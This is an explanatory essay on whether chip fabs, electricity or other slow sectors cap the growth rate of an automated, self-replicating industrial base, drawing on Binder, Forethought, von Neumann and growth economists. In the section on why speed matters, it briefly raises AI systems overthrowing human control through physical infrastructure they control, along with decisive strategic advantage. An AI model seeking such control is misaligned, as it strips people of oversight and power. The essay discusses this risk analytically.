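# Chip fabrication and other slow sectors as limits on a self-replicating industrial base

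## What is a self-replicating industrial base, and why ask about its slowest part?

A self-replicating industrial base is a set of machines, factories, mines and power plants that can together make more of everything they consist of, without human labour. Nobody has built one, but today's industry comes close in one respect, since steelworks supply the steel for new steelworks and machine tools cut parts for other machine tools. However, people still run it at every stage, and the population grows slowly however much factories produce. Researchers have begun to take the idea seriously because AI and robots might remove the need for human labour.

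A self-replicating industrial base assumes full automation, in which AI and robots can do every job in production at a competitive cost. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that physical production has always been limited because nobody can manufacture workers. An extra factory is of little use without workers, which is why people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and why most of the rest goes on replacing worn-out equipment. Once factories can make their own workers, it becomes worthwhile to keep building more factories. In a review of the literature on this scenario, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

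In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, which do the same in turn. They picture an array of machines spread over many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Only the whole array can copy itself, and nobody in this debate expects a single robot to do so. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse include material extraction, robot assembly, new factories and power plants, and the chips that run the AI among the things it must copy.

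Such a base would have to start inside the ordinary economy. In the second part of a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder models investors who divert a share of national output into robot-staffed factories and then reinvest everything those factories make. The new sector stays tiny for a while. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a modelling paper, distinguishes the point when robots building robots can sustain their own growth from the later point when this kind of production rivals conventional manufacturing. The first could pass without much visible effect. For comparison, the world's robot stock most recently doubled in six years by Forethought's count, with people doing most of the work.

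### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate, r, is the continuous rate of growth per year. The doubling time, which is easier to picture, is 0.693 divided by r. A base that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69 and grows to 1,024 times its original size in ten years.

| Doubling time | Growth rate (r) per year | Size after ten years | Output relative to a rival two years behind on the same path |
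|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.39 | about 1,000,000 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 0.69 | about 1,000 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | 0.17 | 5.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 25 years | 0.03 | 1.3 times | 1.06 times |

The bottom row is roughly today's world, where, according to Binder, physical output doubles every few decades. The second row is close to Binder's own estimate for a fully automated economy. Growth at the top row's rate could not last ten years on Earth. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, humans use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a base a million times larger would need a hundred times all of that sunlight unless it used energy far more efficiently. Doubling describes a phase of growth, and the dispute is over how fast growth could be during that phase.

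### The bottleneck claim

For a base to keep growing at a steady rate, every part of it has to grow at that rate. A robot needs motors, bearings, gears, chips and electricity. The machine tools that cut the bearings need bearings and chips of their own, and the power plants need all of these.

The bottleneck claim is that a self-replicating industrial base can grow no faster than its slowest essential input. Suppose that everything except chips can double every year, while chip output doubles every four years. After four years there is sixteen times as much of everything else but only twice the supply of chips. If every machine still needs as many chips as before, seven-eighths of the equipment stands idle, and the working part of the base has only doubled.

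The economists Jones and Tonetti describe the same mechanism in a world that still has human workers. Even when fast-improving machines do most tasks, the tasks left to slowly improving labour hold back total output. Under full automation, labour no longer limits output, and the question becomes which machine or material does. In a caveat to its own fast projections, Forethought says that a type of physical capital could bottleneck growth if its cost falls more slowly than the rest and there is no better alternative to it.

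Most of the disagreement is about which inputs count as "essential". An input that is slow today may not slow anything else for long if users can get by with less of it, replace it, or buy it from a rapidly expanding supplier.

### What a chip factory does

Chips are the leading candidate for the slowest part, followed closely by the machines that make them. A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that each hold many chips. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, puts the cost of a cutting-edge fab at $10 billion to $25 billion. Most of that money buys the hundreds or thousands of specialised machines that carry out thousands of steps on the wafers. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. At a yield of 70%, three chips in ten are scrap, and a new fab has to process real wafers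 for a long time to find out why.

A process node is a generation of chip-making technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), and smaller numbers mean newer nodes, which pack more computing into the same area. Leading-edge chips come from the newest nodes and mature chips from older ones. The Samsung engineer puts the boundary at 7 nm.

Lithography prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light. Fabs use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, for the finest patterns, and deep ultraviolet light (DUV), at 193 nm and longer, for the rest. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the EUV machines in commercial use, which cost around $300 million each. These machines look the hardest to make more of, but they are used mainly for the newest nodes, so a shortage of them would not necessarily cause a general chip shortage.

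### Build time, lead time and doubling time

Arguments about how fast industry could expand often slide between three different durations.

Build time is the time from the start of physical work to the first useful output. The Samsung engineer gives two to four years for a leading-edge fab. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of a fast build. Binder gives its build time as 168 days in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, while MacAskill and Moorhouse give ten months, presumably because they measure to different endpoints.

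Lead time is how long a customer waits from order to delivery, including the queue. The Samsung engineer gives 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation in the customer's fab. The rest of the wait is for parts and for earlier orders to be filled. Lead time can therefore rise or fall with the number of orders, even when the physical work takes just as long.

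Doubling time describes a whole stock or flow, not a single machine. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that the world had some 250 to 300 EUV machines installed and would have about 700 by the end of the decade. At that rate the stock would double in somewhat under four years, more than twice as long as the wait for any one machine.

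The number of fabs can double in less time than it takes to build one. If a country has 100 fabs and each takes two years to build, starting 100 more today doubles its stock in two years. Starting 300 gives it 400 fabs in two years, which is two doublings in one build time. The difficulty is equipping 300 new fabs when suppliers normally equip far fewer.

That burden rises steeply with speed. If a stock doubles every T years and each unit takes L years to build, there must be 2^(L/T) − 1 units under construction for every working one. With a two-year build time, a two-year doubling requires one fab under construction for every fab in operation, a one-year doubling requires three, and a five-month doubling requires about 27. In the last case, nearly all the capital the base has ever made is in unfinished buildings. Forethought similarly finds that doubling the number of robots in five months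 would mean building new factories in weeks, instead of the one to two years that is normal now, at a much higher cost if it is possible at all.

A short build time does not guarantee fast growth. A workshop that can be built in a month but makes only a tenth of its own value in new equipment each year will still take about seven years to double. Growth also depends on the share of output that goes back into the base. In a toy case from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could copy themselves every two years, but a quarter of them make other goods, so the stock grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

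### Why the speed matters

Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and that military power still depends on industrial capacity. An automated economy would need no defence workers to build its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", in which an actor's lead, technological and otherwise, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". War is the obvious route to domination. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores another, in which the country that leads in AI grows until every other country is small by comparison, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

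This route depends heavily on doubling time. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output while the other three-quarters doubles every 25 years. If the country doubles its output every three months, it passes the rest of the world combined in about five months. If it has to wait for fabs and doubles every four years, passing the rest of the world takes seven or eight years. The essay deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. That omission matters little in the first case but a great deal in the second, because seven years is long enough for rivals to copy the technology, cut off supplies or start a war.

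It also matters who grows fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states could outgrow democracies by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the possibility that such a state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial one, and why twice a rival's GDP could amount to thirty years of technological lead. Forethought notes that many of the ways AI systems might overthrow human control involve new physical infrastructure that they control, so a faster industrial explosion would bring that danger closer.

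If chips do set the pace, outsiders get a warning, because fabs are enormous and take years to build. The Samsung engineer says signs such as construction sites and equipment orders would be visible long before the new capacity had any effect, leaving time for safety research and for political institutions to adapt. But the engineer adds that AI could still improve quickly through better algorithms, which need no new hardware, so slow fabs might delay industrial growth without delaying progress in the AI that directs it.

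### The two camps

Some expect chip production to limit how fast the industrial base can grow. The Samsung engineer expects that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the annual growth rate of chip-making capacity by only 20 to 30% over two to three years. For advanced chips, that means going from 14% to at most about 18%. The engineer expects humanoid robots to make little difference to this estimate. Patel expects EUV machines to be the tightest limit on computing power for AI by 2030.

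The other camp holds that money and redesign will overcome the limits set by slow sectors. Binder argues this most clearly. In the comments under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader had assumed that doubling cutting-edge chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. Binder replied that chip-making is a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that a sector with long lead times can compensate by expanding its production.

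The two sides are partly answering different questions. Patel and the Samsung engineer start from today's chip industry, with its current suppliers and orders, and look a few years ahead. Binder asks how fast an economy could grow with today's technology once it had reorganized for growth. It is also unclear which chips are meant. A commenter suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to scale up quickly, while chips at older nodes would be "very doable".

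Binder conceded that the analysis might have missed a chip bottleneck because the data count chip-making as part of a larger sector. The reader who pressed the point acknowledged that chips might not limit growth until after the fourth doubling, when the rest of the industrial base would be sixteen times its starting size.

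## Does the slowest input set the growth rate?

The claim that the slowest input sets the growth rate assumes that users of that input cannot get by with less of it, and that its supply keeps growing slowly however much the rest of the base invests in expanding it. Economists have studied both assumptions, mostly in models where human labour is the slow input, and the supply assumption turns out to matter more.

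### Fixed proportions

Suppose a recipe allows no substitution at all, so that each robot needs exactly so many chips and so many kilograms of steel. Output is then the minimum of what each input allows:

output = min(chips ÷ chips per robot, steel ÷ steel per robot)

If production needs inputs in fixed proportions, extra steel adds nothing to output while chips are short. Economists call this relationship a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who pioneered input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry.

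If the supply of each input grows at its own constant rate, output must end up growing at the slowest of those rates. A surplus of the slowest input only delays this. In the earlier case, chip supply doubles every four years and everything else doubles every year. A base that starts with eight times as many chips as it needs uses up the surplus in four years, and after that it doubles only every four years.

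### Partial substitution

Few recipes are that rigid. Designers can often make one chip do the work of two, or accept a clumsier machine that needs fewer of them. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for fixed proportions, and the standard formula for other values is the constant-elasticity one:

output = [w·C^ρ + (1 − w)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

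Here C is the quantity of chips, X is the quantity of everything else, and w is the weight on chips. If C and X both start at one, w is also chips' initial share of total cost.

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2CX/(C + X), where C is chips and X is everything else. One unit of each input makes one unit of output. If chips stay at one unit, twice as much of everything else raises output to 1.33, ten times as much to 1.82, and a hundred times as much to 1.98. Output stays below 2 however much X grows.

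That limit depends steeply on both the elasticity and the weight. The table gives the highest output the base can reach, relative to a starting output of 1, if chips stay fixed and everything else grows without limit.

| Elasticity of substitution | Chips are 50% of cost | Chips are 5% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

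Output can therefore grow a lot while the supply of a cheap input stays fixed, if that input has even modest substitutes. With chips at 5% of cost and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling every other input four times with no extra chips raises output about ninefold. Chips then account for 46% of total cost, and each one is worth about 84 times as much output as before. Such high prices would justify a great deal of redesign and many new fabs, though the calculation excludes new fabs by holding chips fixed.

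*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) bases its growth model on this formula, with an elasticity of substitution below one between the tasks that make up production. Every task is therefore essential, and output stays finite even if most tasks are done in infinite amounts. Within a task, however, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and a new procedure can replace an old one. The model therefore treats the task as essential, but not whatever performs it today. For example, a robot has to control its motors somehow, but the model doesn't imply that it needs a leading-edge chip to do so.

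The gains still come slowly in their simulations. Output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration that automation brings. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only once automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. A reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), attributes the slow growth almost entirely to the assumed elasticity of 0.2, and hardly at all to the pace of automation, about 2% a year. It adds that the elasticity eventually stops mattering.

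The value of 0.2 is low. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, though neither figure is about chips, for which past shortages are better evidence. The exact value matters less than it might seem, because whenever the elasticity is below one, output ends up growing at the rate of the slowest-growing input, just as it does with fixed proportions. Substitution allows a limited number of doublings before then, a little over four in the case where output can reach twenty times its starting level.

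The elasticity σ affects growth only while the proportions between inputs are changing. If chips and everything else both double, the formula gives twice the output for any value of σ. In steady growth the proportions stay constant, so the question is whether chips can grow as fast as the other inputs.

If human labour is the slow input, factories cannot make more of it. On one path in Jones and Tonetti's model, people keep a small set of tasks for ever, and growth eventually falls back to the slow pace at which people get better at those tasks. On another, machines take over every task and growth explodes. The two paths look very similar for the first 75 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) similarly finds that when tasks are strong complements and automation proceeds at a steady pace, growth is slow at first and then extremely fast, because automating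 the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

Factories make fabs and everything in them, just as they make other machines, so an industrial base that needs more chips can put more of its output into building fabs.

### Moving resources into the slow sector

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out how fast an economy can grow when it makes its goods out of one another. He had presented the paper at Princeton in 1932. His economy consists of a list of processes, each of which uses up certain goods and delivers others one period later. Somebody has to decide how intensively to run each process. If the whole economy is to grow by a factor α every period, then for every good

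α × (amount that all processes use up) ≤ amount that all processes make

For any given mix of processes, the growth factor is the lowest ratio of output to input among all the goods. This is almost the same as saying that the slowest input sets the growth rate. But the mix can be chosen, and von Neumann proved that at least one mix makes this lowest ratio as high as the technology allows. The best growth factor is unique even when several mixes achieve it. It corresponds to what economists call the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests everything.

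The growth rate depends on how the base divides its production between machines and chips. Suppose a production line uses up one machine and one chip a year, and can make either six machines or three chips in that time. A base with 300 machines and 300 chips can run 300 lines. If it splits the lines evenly between the two products, it ends the year with 900 machines and 450 chips. That is enough for only 450 lines, so the base has grown by half and 450 machines stand idle. If it puts 200 lines on chips and 100 on machines, it ends the year with 600 of each and has doubled.

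Chips are the slow product in both cases. With the even split, they limit growth to 50%. With the best split, they take up two-thirds of the lines, but the base doubles. A projection based only on the even split would therefore put the growth limit far too low.

Prices push production towards the better mix. In von Neumann's model a good in surplus has a price of zero, so the idle machines would be worthless and their makers would have a strong reason to switch to chips. He also proved that the interest factor equals the growth factor on the fastest path, so an economy that doubles every year on that path would have an annual interest rate of 100%.

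Von Neumann assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling a process's inputs doubles its output. He also assumed that natural resources and labour could expand without limit, and that the economy reinvested everything beyond its workers' necessities. The labour assumption was a simplification in 1932, but it would be nearly accurate under full automation. The assumptions about natural resources and constant returns would still be simplifications.

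Von Neumann's model can include long construction projects. He divided any process longer than one period into one-period steps and counted the unfinished products as extra goods. With one-year periods, a fab that takes three years to build is first a site with one year of work done, then a site with two years done, then a working fab. The construction time lowers the growth factor but does not determine it alone.

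### The payback bound

Solving von Neumann's model requires recipes for the whole economy. A cruder calculation needs only one sector and gives a ceiling on growth.

The payback time, T, is the time a sector's equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself, counting all indirect inputs. For example, suppose a chip sector makes a million chips a year, and adding capacity for another million a year uses up 200,000 chips. Some of these go into the new fab's equipment, and suppliers use up the rest in making that equipment and the steel, concrete and power the fab needs. The sector makes 200,000 chips in a fifth of a year, so T is 0.2 years.

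To grow at rate r, the sector must add capacity for r million chips a year, every year. That takes r × 200,000 chips, and the sector has only a million to give. So r × T cannot exceed 1, or

r ≤ 1/T

In the example, r cannot exceed 5 per year, so the chip sector cannot double in less than about seven weeks. This limit does not depend on the price or supply of anything except chips, so it would be the same even if machines, buildings and energy were free. With a payback time of four years, the shortest possible doubling time would be 2.8 years, and a base that needed chips in fixed proportion could not keep doubling faster than that.

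Every sector has such a limit, and the lowest one applies to the whole base. The actual growth rate is usually lower still, because making everything else also takes resources. In the example with production lines, chips could triple every year if machines took no resources to make, and machines could grow sixfold if chips took none, but a base that has to make both can only double.

The real growth rate can be far below the ceiling, because suppliers' factories must grow as well. Imagine two sectors, each of which needs a full year of the other's output to double its own capacity and none of its own. Considered alone, neither has a ceiling, because the other's product is assumed to be free. Together they cannot grow faster than r = 1, because each can expand only if the other does. A list of payback times for each sector can therefore rule out fast growth but cannot show that it is possible.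 Binder has computed both the ceilings and the overall rate from official US tables.

Payback times also depend on production methods. If engineers halve the number of chips that go into a new fab and its supply chain, T halves and the ceiling doubles. Running equipment around the clock shortens T too, because the same machines make more in a year. Substitution can shorten the payback time of an input that the base makes for itself, but it cannot remove the limit set by a truly fixed input.

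### A long build time is not a doubling time

The payback bound includes the inputs to new capacity but not the time needed to build it. Adding build time requires one more equation, which the survey *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) traces to a 1935 model by the economist Michał Kalecki, in which investment becomes productive only after a fixed delay.

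Let g be the productivity of capital, meaning the amount of new capital that one unit of working capital makes in a year, after making up for wear. Let L be the build time. Capital that starts work today is capital that the base began to build L years ago, when it had less working capital to build with. If the base grows steadily at rate r, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−rL). So

r = g·exp(−rL)

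The left side rises with r and the right side falls, so exactly one positive value of r satisfies the equation. According to the survey, this value is the highest growth rate the economy can attain. Bambi (2008) proved in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* that an economy of this type has a single steady growth path.

The equation has no simple solution, but a proposed value of r is easy to check. For example, r = 0.35 satisfies it when g = 1 and L = 3, because exp(−1.05) is about 0.35. The table gives the result for this case and some others.

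| Capital productivity (g) per year | Build time (L) | Growth rate (r) per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.57 | 1.22 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 0.35 | 1.98 years |
| 10 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.07 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.75 | 0.40 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 0.83 | 0.84 years |

With g = 1, a three-year build time nearly triples the doubling time, from 0.69 years to 1.98, but the base still doubles in less time than it takes to finish one project. With g = 10 and the same build time, it doubles in 0.84 years, less than a third of the build time.

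The doubling time is shorter than the build time whenever capital can produce more than about 1.39 times its own value during one build time. For a three-year build, this requires g above 0.46. Below that, the doubling time is longer than the build time, and the low productivity of capital limits growth more than the build time does.

In the table, a tenfold rise in g at a three-year build time makes growth only 2.4 times as fast, and then cutting the build time to one year roughly doubles it again. Once the base grows by a factor of more than about 2.7 during one build time, a 1% cut in build time adds more to growth than a 1% gain in productivity. Construction schedules therefore matter much more if the base is to double in months than if it is to double in years.

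In a sample of firms cited in the survey, facilities took about two years on average to install. With g = 1, a two-year delay gives a doubling time of 1.6 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu modeled a delay in which investment feeds through gradually instead of arriving all at once after L years. When the average delay equals the time capital takes to produce its own value, growth falls to 62% of what it would be with no delay. A fixed delay of the same length gives a similar figure, 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that delays matter less than the uncertainty in their other estimates and can safely be ignored.

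That conclusion does not hold for much more productive capital. With g = 10 and an average delay of three years, a gradual delay cuts growth from 10 per year to 1.67, and a fixed delay cuts it to 0.83, about half the rate with a gradual delay. A fab that could ship some chips while crews were still fitting out the rest of the building would be closer to the gradual case, so growth would be faster.

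### What the slow sector absorbs

An economy that grows fast but builds fabs slowly must have many fabs under construction at once. If the economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build, builders must start eight fabs for every one they are now finishing, because the economy will be eight times as large when the new ones open.

Von Neumann's result that the interest rate equals the growth rate gives the same factor of eight. In an economy that doubles every year, money tied up for three years has to return eightfold, so a fab that takes three years to build and is paid for entirely on the first day effectively costs eight times as much as one that opens at once.

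How much this matters depends on what share of the economy's capital is fabs. Take a base with g = 1 in which most equipment is ready immediately, a certain share of capital takes three years to build, and every unit of output needs both kinds in fixed proportion. Without build times, the slow kind would take up the same share of output as its share of capital. The table gives the results with the delay, on the pessimistic assumption that the builders pay the full cost at the start.

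| Share of capital with a three-year build time | Doubling time of the whole base | Share of output that goes into the slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 years | 0% |
| 1% | 0.78 years | 13% |
| 5% | 0.96 years | 31% |
| 20% | 1.27 years | 56% |
| 100% | 1.98 years | 100% |

If 5% of capital is in fabs that take three years to build, the base still doubles in slightly less than a year, but the fabs and their equipment use almost a third of its output. If the spending is spread evenly over the three years, the base doubles in 0.82 years and the fabs and their equipment use about a fifth of its output. Binder's reply to the worry about chips relies on this arithmetic.

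The reply does not settle the matter. The sector that builds fabs would have to grow from 5% of investment to 31%, which means six times as many lithography machines, clean rooms and purification plants for an economy of the same size. The calculation assumes that these would cost no more per unit in an order six times as large, and it leaves out the chips that go into the fabs.

The equation describes steady growth, with the pipeline of unfinished fabs already full. A base that started from today's pipeline could spend without limit and still wait three years for its first extra fab. Until then, its new chip capacity would depend on projects already under way. Bambi found that an economy with construction delays oscillates as it approaches its steady growth path. New fabs might therefore arrive in waves, with chips scarce before each wave and plentiful after it.

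### When the claim does hold

The bottleneck claim is more or less true for the first few years. If the rest of the base doubles every year from the start, chips can fall far behind before the first extra fab opens. Existing fabs may raise their output, and users can use chips more sparingly, but investment in new fabs cannot help until they are built.

The claim also holds over the long run for an item that the base needs in large quantities to make more of that same item. A long build time slows growth further. Suppose the chip sector has a payback time of 0.2 years, and builders must commit all the chips for a new fab three years before it opens. The shortest doubling time then rises from seven weeks to just over a year, which would still be extremely fast for an industrial base. With a payback time of four years and the same build time, the sector would need about 4.4 years to double,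 against 2.8 with no wait, so most of the doubling time comes from the payback time.

More spending cannot increase some inputs. If few people know how to install and tune a certain machine, and training more takes years, starting eight times as many fabs will mainly raise those people's wages. The same applies to a mineral found in few places or to sites with unusual geology. Such an input behaves like human labour in Jones and Tonetti's model. If it grows at 5% a year and nothing can replace it well, the base will end up growing at the same rate. Von Neumann excluded this case by assuming that labour and natural resources could expand without limit.

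Full automation would turn some of these fixed pools into ordinary inputs. Once an AI system has a specialist's skill, copying it takes computing power, which the base can make. Learning the skill may still take time on physical machines, and copying doesn't shorten that time. Sites and minerals would remain limited, though the limits may be distant. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that urban and built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for growth of almost two orders of magnitude.

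They give odds of 10 to 33% that limits on how fast an economy can accumulate inputs, including physical capital, will keep world output from growing by 30% a year. Part of their reasoning is that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, so 30% is only twice a rate that a large country has already reached. At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. Their odds are therefore of little use for judging whether an industrial base could double in one year or six months, where delays and fixed inputs matter much more.

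Many inputs probably fall between the two extremes, where extra spending expands the supply but with diminishing returns. Suppose that once the stock of an input has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes four times the annual investment. If the base needs the input in fixed proportion, the share of output invested in it doubles each time the base doubles. An input that takes 1% of output at the start takes 2% after one doubling, 64% after six, and more than all output after seven. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a general version of this result, in which inputs are needed in fixed proportions and the one with the worst returns to investment comes to dominate the investment budget and slows growth. The effect is weaker if the inputs can partly replace each other.

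Diminishing returns are the most awkward case for chips because they look harmless at first. During the early doublings, a sector with diminishing returns behaves like any other small sector with a growing budget, and we could learn little about the seventh doubling from data on an economy of today's size. This is one way chips could become the limit only after several doublings, as Binder's commenter suspected.

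As long as extra spending can enlarge every sector in proportion, the upper limit on the growth of a self-replicating industrial base comes from the sector that would take longest to reproduce itself if everything else were free. Build time alone therefore does not identify the bottleneck.

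## Which sector do economic models find slowest?

In the four parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder estimates how quickly each sector of an automated economy could reproduce itself. In his estimates, electricity is the slowest sector and computing is among the fastest. He uses official statistics that average over whole industries, which works well for electricity but much less well for the machines that make chips.

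### How Binder calculates the growth rate

Binder starts with the 2017 US input-output tables, the most recent set, which are divided into 398 sectors. Each sector is described by what it uses up per dollar of output, what equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of output, and how much of those wear out in a year. One entry, for example, gives the value of the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.

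Binder then replaces the workers with two new sectors, robots and computing. Every other sector buys from these two in proportion to the wages it used to pay. Physical jobs need a robot body, which costs $30,000 in the central case, and all jobs need computing from a data centre. Production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The economy reinvests everything and does not trade. Finally, Binder solves von Neumann's problem for this economy.

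If plants run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, the growth rate is 0.79 per year and output doubles in ten and a half months. Higher mining and energy costs and construction delays lower the rate to 0.59 and lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. Binder notes that the basic result, a doubling in about a year, agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for Forethought. Their estimate does not rank the sectors, so the agreement does not show which one is slowest.

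In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from 1.1% today, and construction almost 20%, up from under 5%. Electronics would rise from 1.1% to 6.4%, and data centres would account for only 0.5%. These small shares are Binder's main reason for doubting that chips would hold growth back.

The result is more sensitive to the cost of computing than Binder's summary suggests. Binder writes there that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in Part 1 the same change cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from ten and a half months to a year and a half. Growth is still fast by any historical standard, but the slowdown is large.

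### Why electricity comes out slowest

Part 4 gives payback times for individual sectors. Binder calculates them for a version of the 2017 economy without the offices and other facilities that only human workers need, and ignores construction delays. The table compares an economy with today's energy sources to one that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms. Each sector's ceiling is its payback bound, 1/T.

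| Sector | Payback time, today's energy | Ceiling on r per year | Payback time, all solar | Ceiling on r per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 88.6 |
| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 | 1.6 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 | 19 days | 19.0 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 | 10 days | 35.6 |
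| Growth rate of the whole economy | | 1.15 | | 0.48 |

With today's energy sources, no single sector determines how fast the economy grows. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, but its growth ceiling is still almost eight times the growth rate of the whole economy. The economy grows more slowly than any sector's ceiling because sectors also need each other's products. Even when Binder assumes all energy is free, the overall growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

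In the all-solar economy, electricity is close to being the only limit on growth. It caps the growth rate at 0.64 per year, and the whole economy reaches three-quarters of that. Output doubles in about 17 months, compared with seven months on today's energy sources.

Solar power is slow in this sense because it needs nearly all its energy input at the start. Factories use a great deal of energy to make a solar farm's panels, frames and cables, whereas a gas-fired power station takes little energy to build and burns its fuel as it runs. In an all-electric economy, smelters and furnaces that used to burn coal or gas also draw on the same power supply. As a check, Binder compared the payback times with published engineering estimates and found that present-day energy technologies typically take around a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them.

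Burning fossil fuels could avoid the slowdown, but not for long. Binder estimates that oil could not support much more than a doubling of today's capital stock, and that burning coal on the scale needed would be catastrophic for the climate. Storage slows growth on solar power further. In Part 1, at the costs projected for 2030, an all-solar grid allows a growth rate of 0.68 without batteries and 0.45 with four hours of them. A commenter objected that four hours was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

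Computing has a short payback time because the robots and AI systems that build servers use only a small part of the computing those servers eventually provide. This figure covers the services that data centres sell, and does not measure how many chips go into building a fab or how quickly the makers of fab equipment could expand.

The table has no row for semiconductors, but Binder finds that the two energy sectors have the longest payback times, which puts the payback time for chips below the 30 days for electric power. Chips alone could limit the economy to a growth rate of 1.15 only if their true payback time were more than ten times as long. An error that large seems unlikely for chips in general, but the estimate is much less informative about leading-edge chips, which are only part of that sector.

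### The first doubling takes longest

Part 2 asks how quickly today's economy could change into the fast-growing one. Binder imagines a planner who decides where each sector's output goes, while consumption and foreign trade stay at their current levels. Machinery and metals double within months, but utilities (electricity, gas and water) take several years.

| Output of utilities | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
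|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Quadruples | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Reaches eight times today's level | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Utilities grow slowly because power generation needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of output and is already so large that few resources elsewhere in the economy are available to enlarge it. Machinery, by contrast, starts small, and the planner can redirect much of its output from ordinary customers to factories that make more machinery.

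However, the industries that make machines and buildings limit the economy before electricity does. Binder finds that reinvesting more than about 70% of output does not bring the first doubling any closer, because these industries cannot absorb more. Electricity has to wait for them to grow. Rankings of the "slowest" sectors should therefore be read with care, because the sector whose output doubles last may be waiting for a small one upstream. Chip-making equipment could in principle be such an upstream sector.

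Even if builders could recover all the materials and equipment in buildings and machines the economy no longer needs, electricity would double at most a few months sooner, because much of this surplus is housing.

Construction delays add more time. Binder expects them to average four to six months, so the first doubling of utilities would take about four years even with plants running around the clock. With a one-year delay on everything and only 30% of output reinvested, it would take 6.7 years. Binder's rule of thumb is that electricity doubles in four years, then again in two more.

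The four-year figure assumes that automated construction works well from the start. Binder acknowledges that early projects may take longer while robots learn the work, and that investors may take time to redirect their money. But industry may shift towards automation and machine-building before AI can do every job, which would shorten the transition.

### How chip factories enter the model

Part 1 assumes that every building takes the same time to put up, whether it will hold a chemical plant or a chip line, and that equipment has a separate, shorter delay. A two-year delay on all construction cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. Because builders spend the money gradually, Binder estimates the effective delay at about half the construction time, so a two-year delay corresponds to a build time of around four years. Even if every building in the economy took as long as a slow fab, output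 would still double in about 17 months.

In Part 3, each sector has its own construction delay, and 19 industries have an extra delay between finishing a plant and getting useful output from it. These include semiconductor fabs, steelworks, refineries and cement plants. Advanced chips also spend about 90 days being processed in the fab, so the economy has to commit the materials and energy three months before it gets the chip.

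Binder assumes that full automation would cut both these commissioning delays and the 90-day wafer cycle to about a third of their current length. In an economy with a growth rate of 1 per year, a 90-day wait makes a chip effectively 28% more expensive than one that arrives at once, while a 30-day wait adds only 9%. Binder makes the same threefold assumption for nearly every industry outside farming and forestry, but lists the time a fab needs to bring up its yield among the processes that no amount of management could eliminate.

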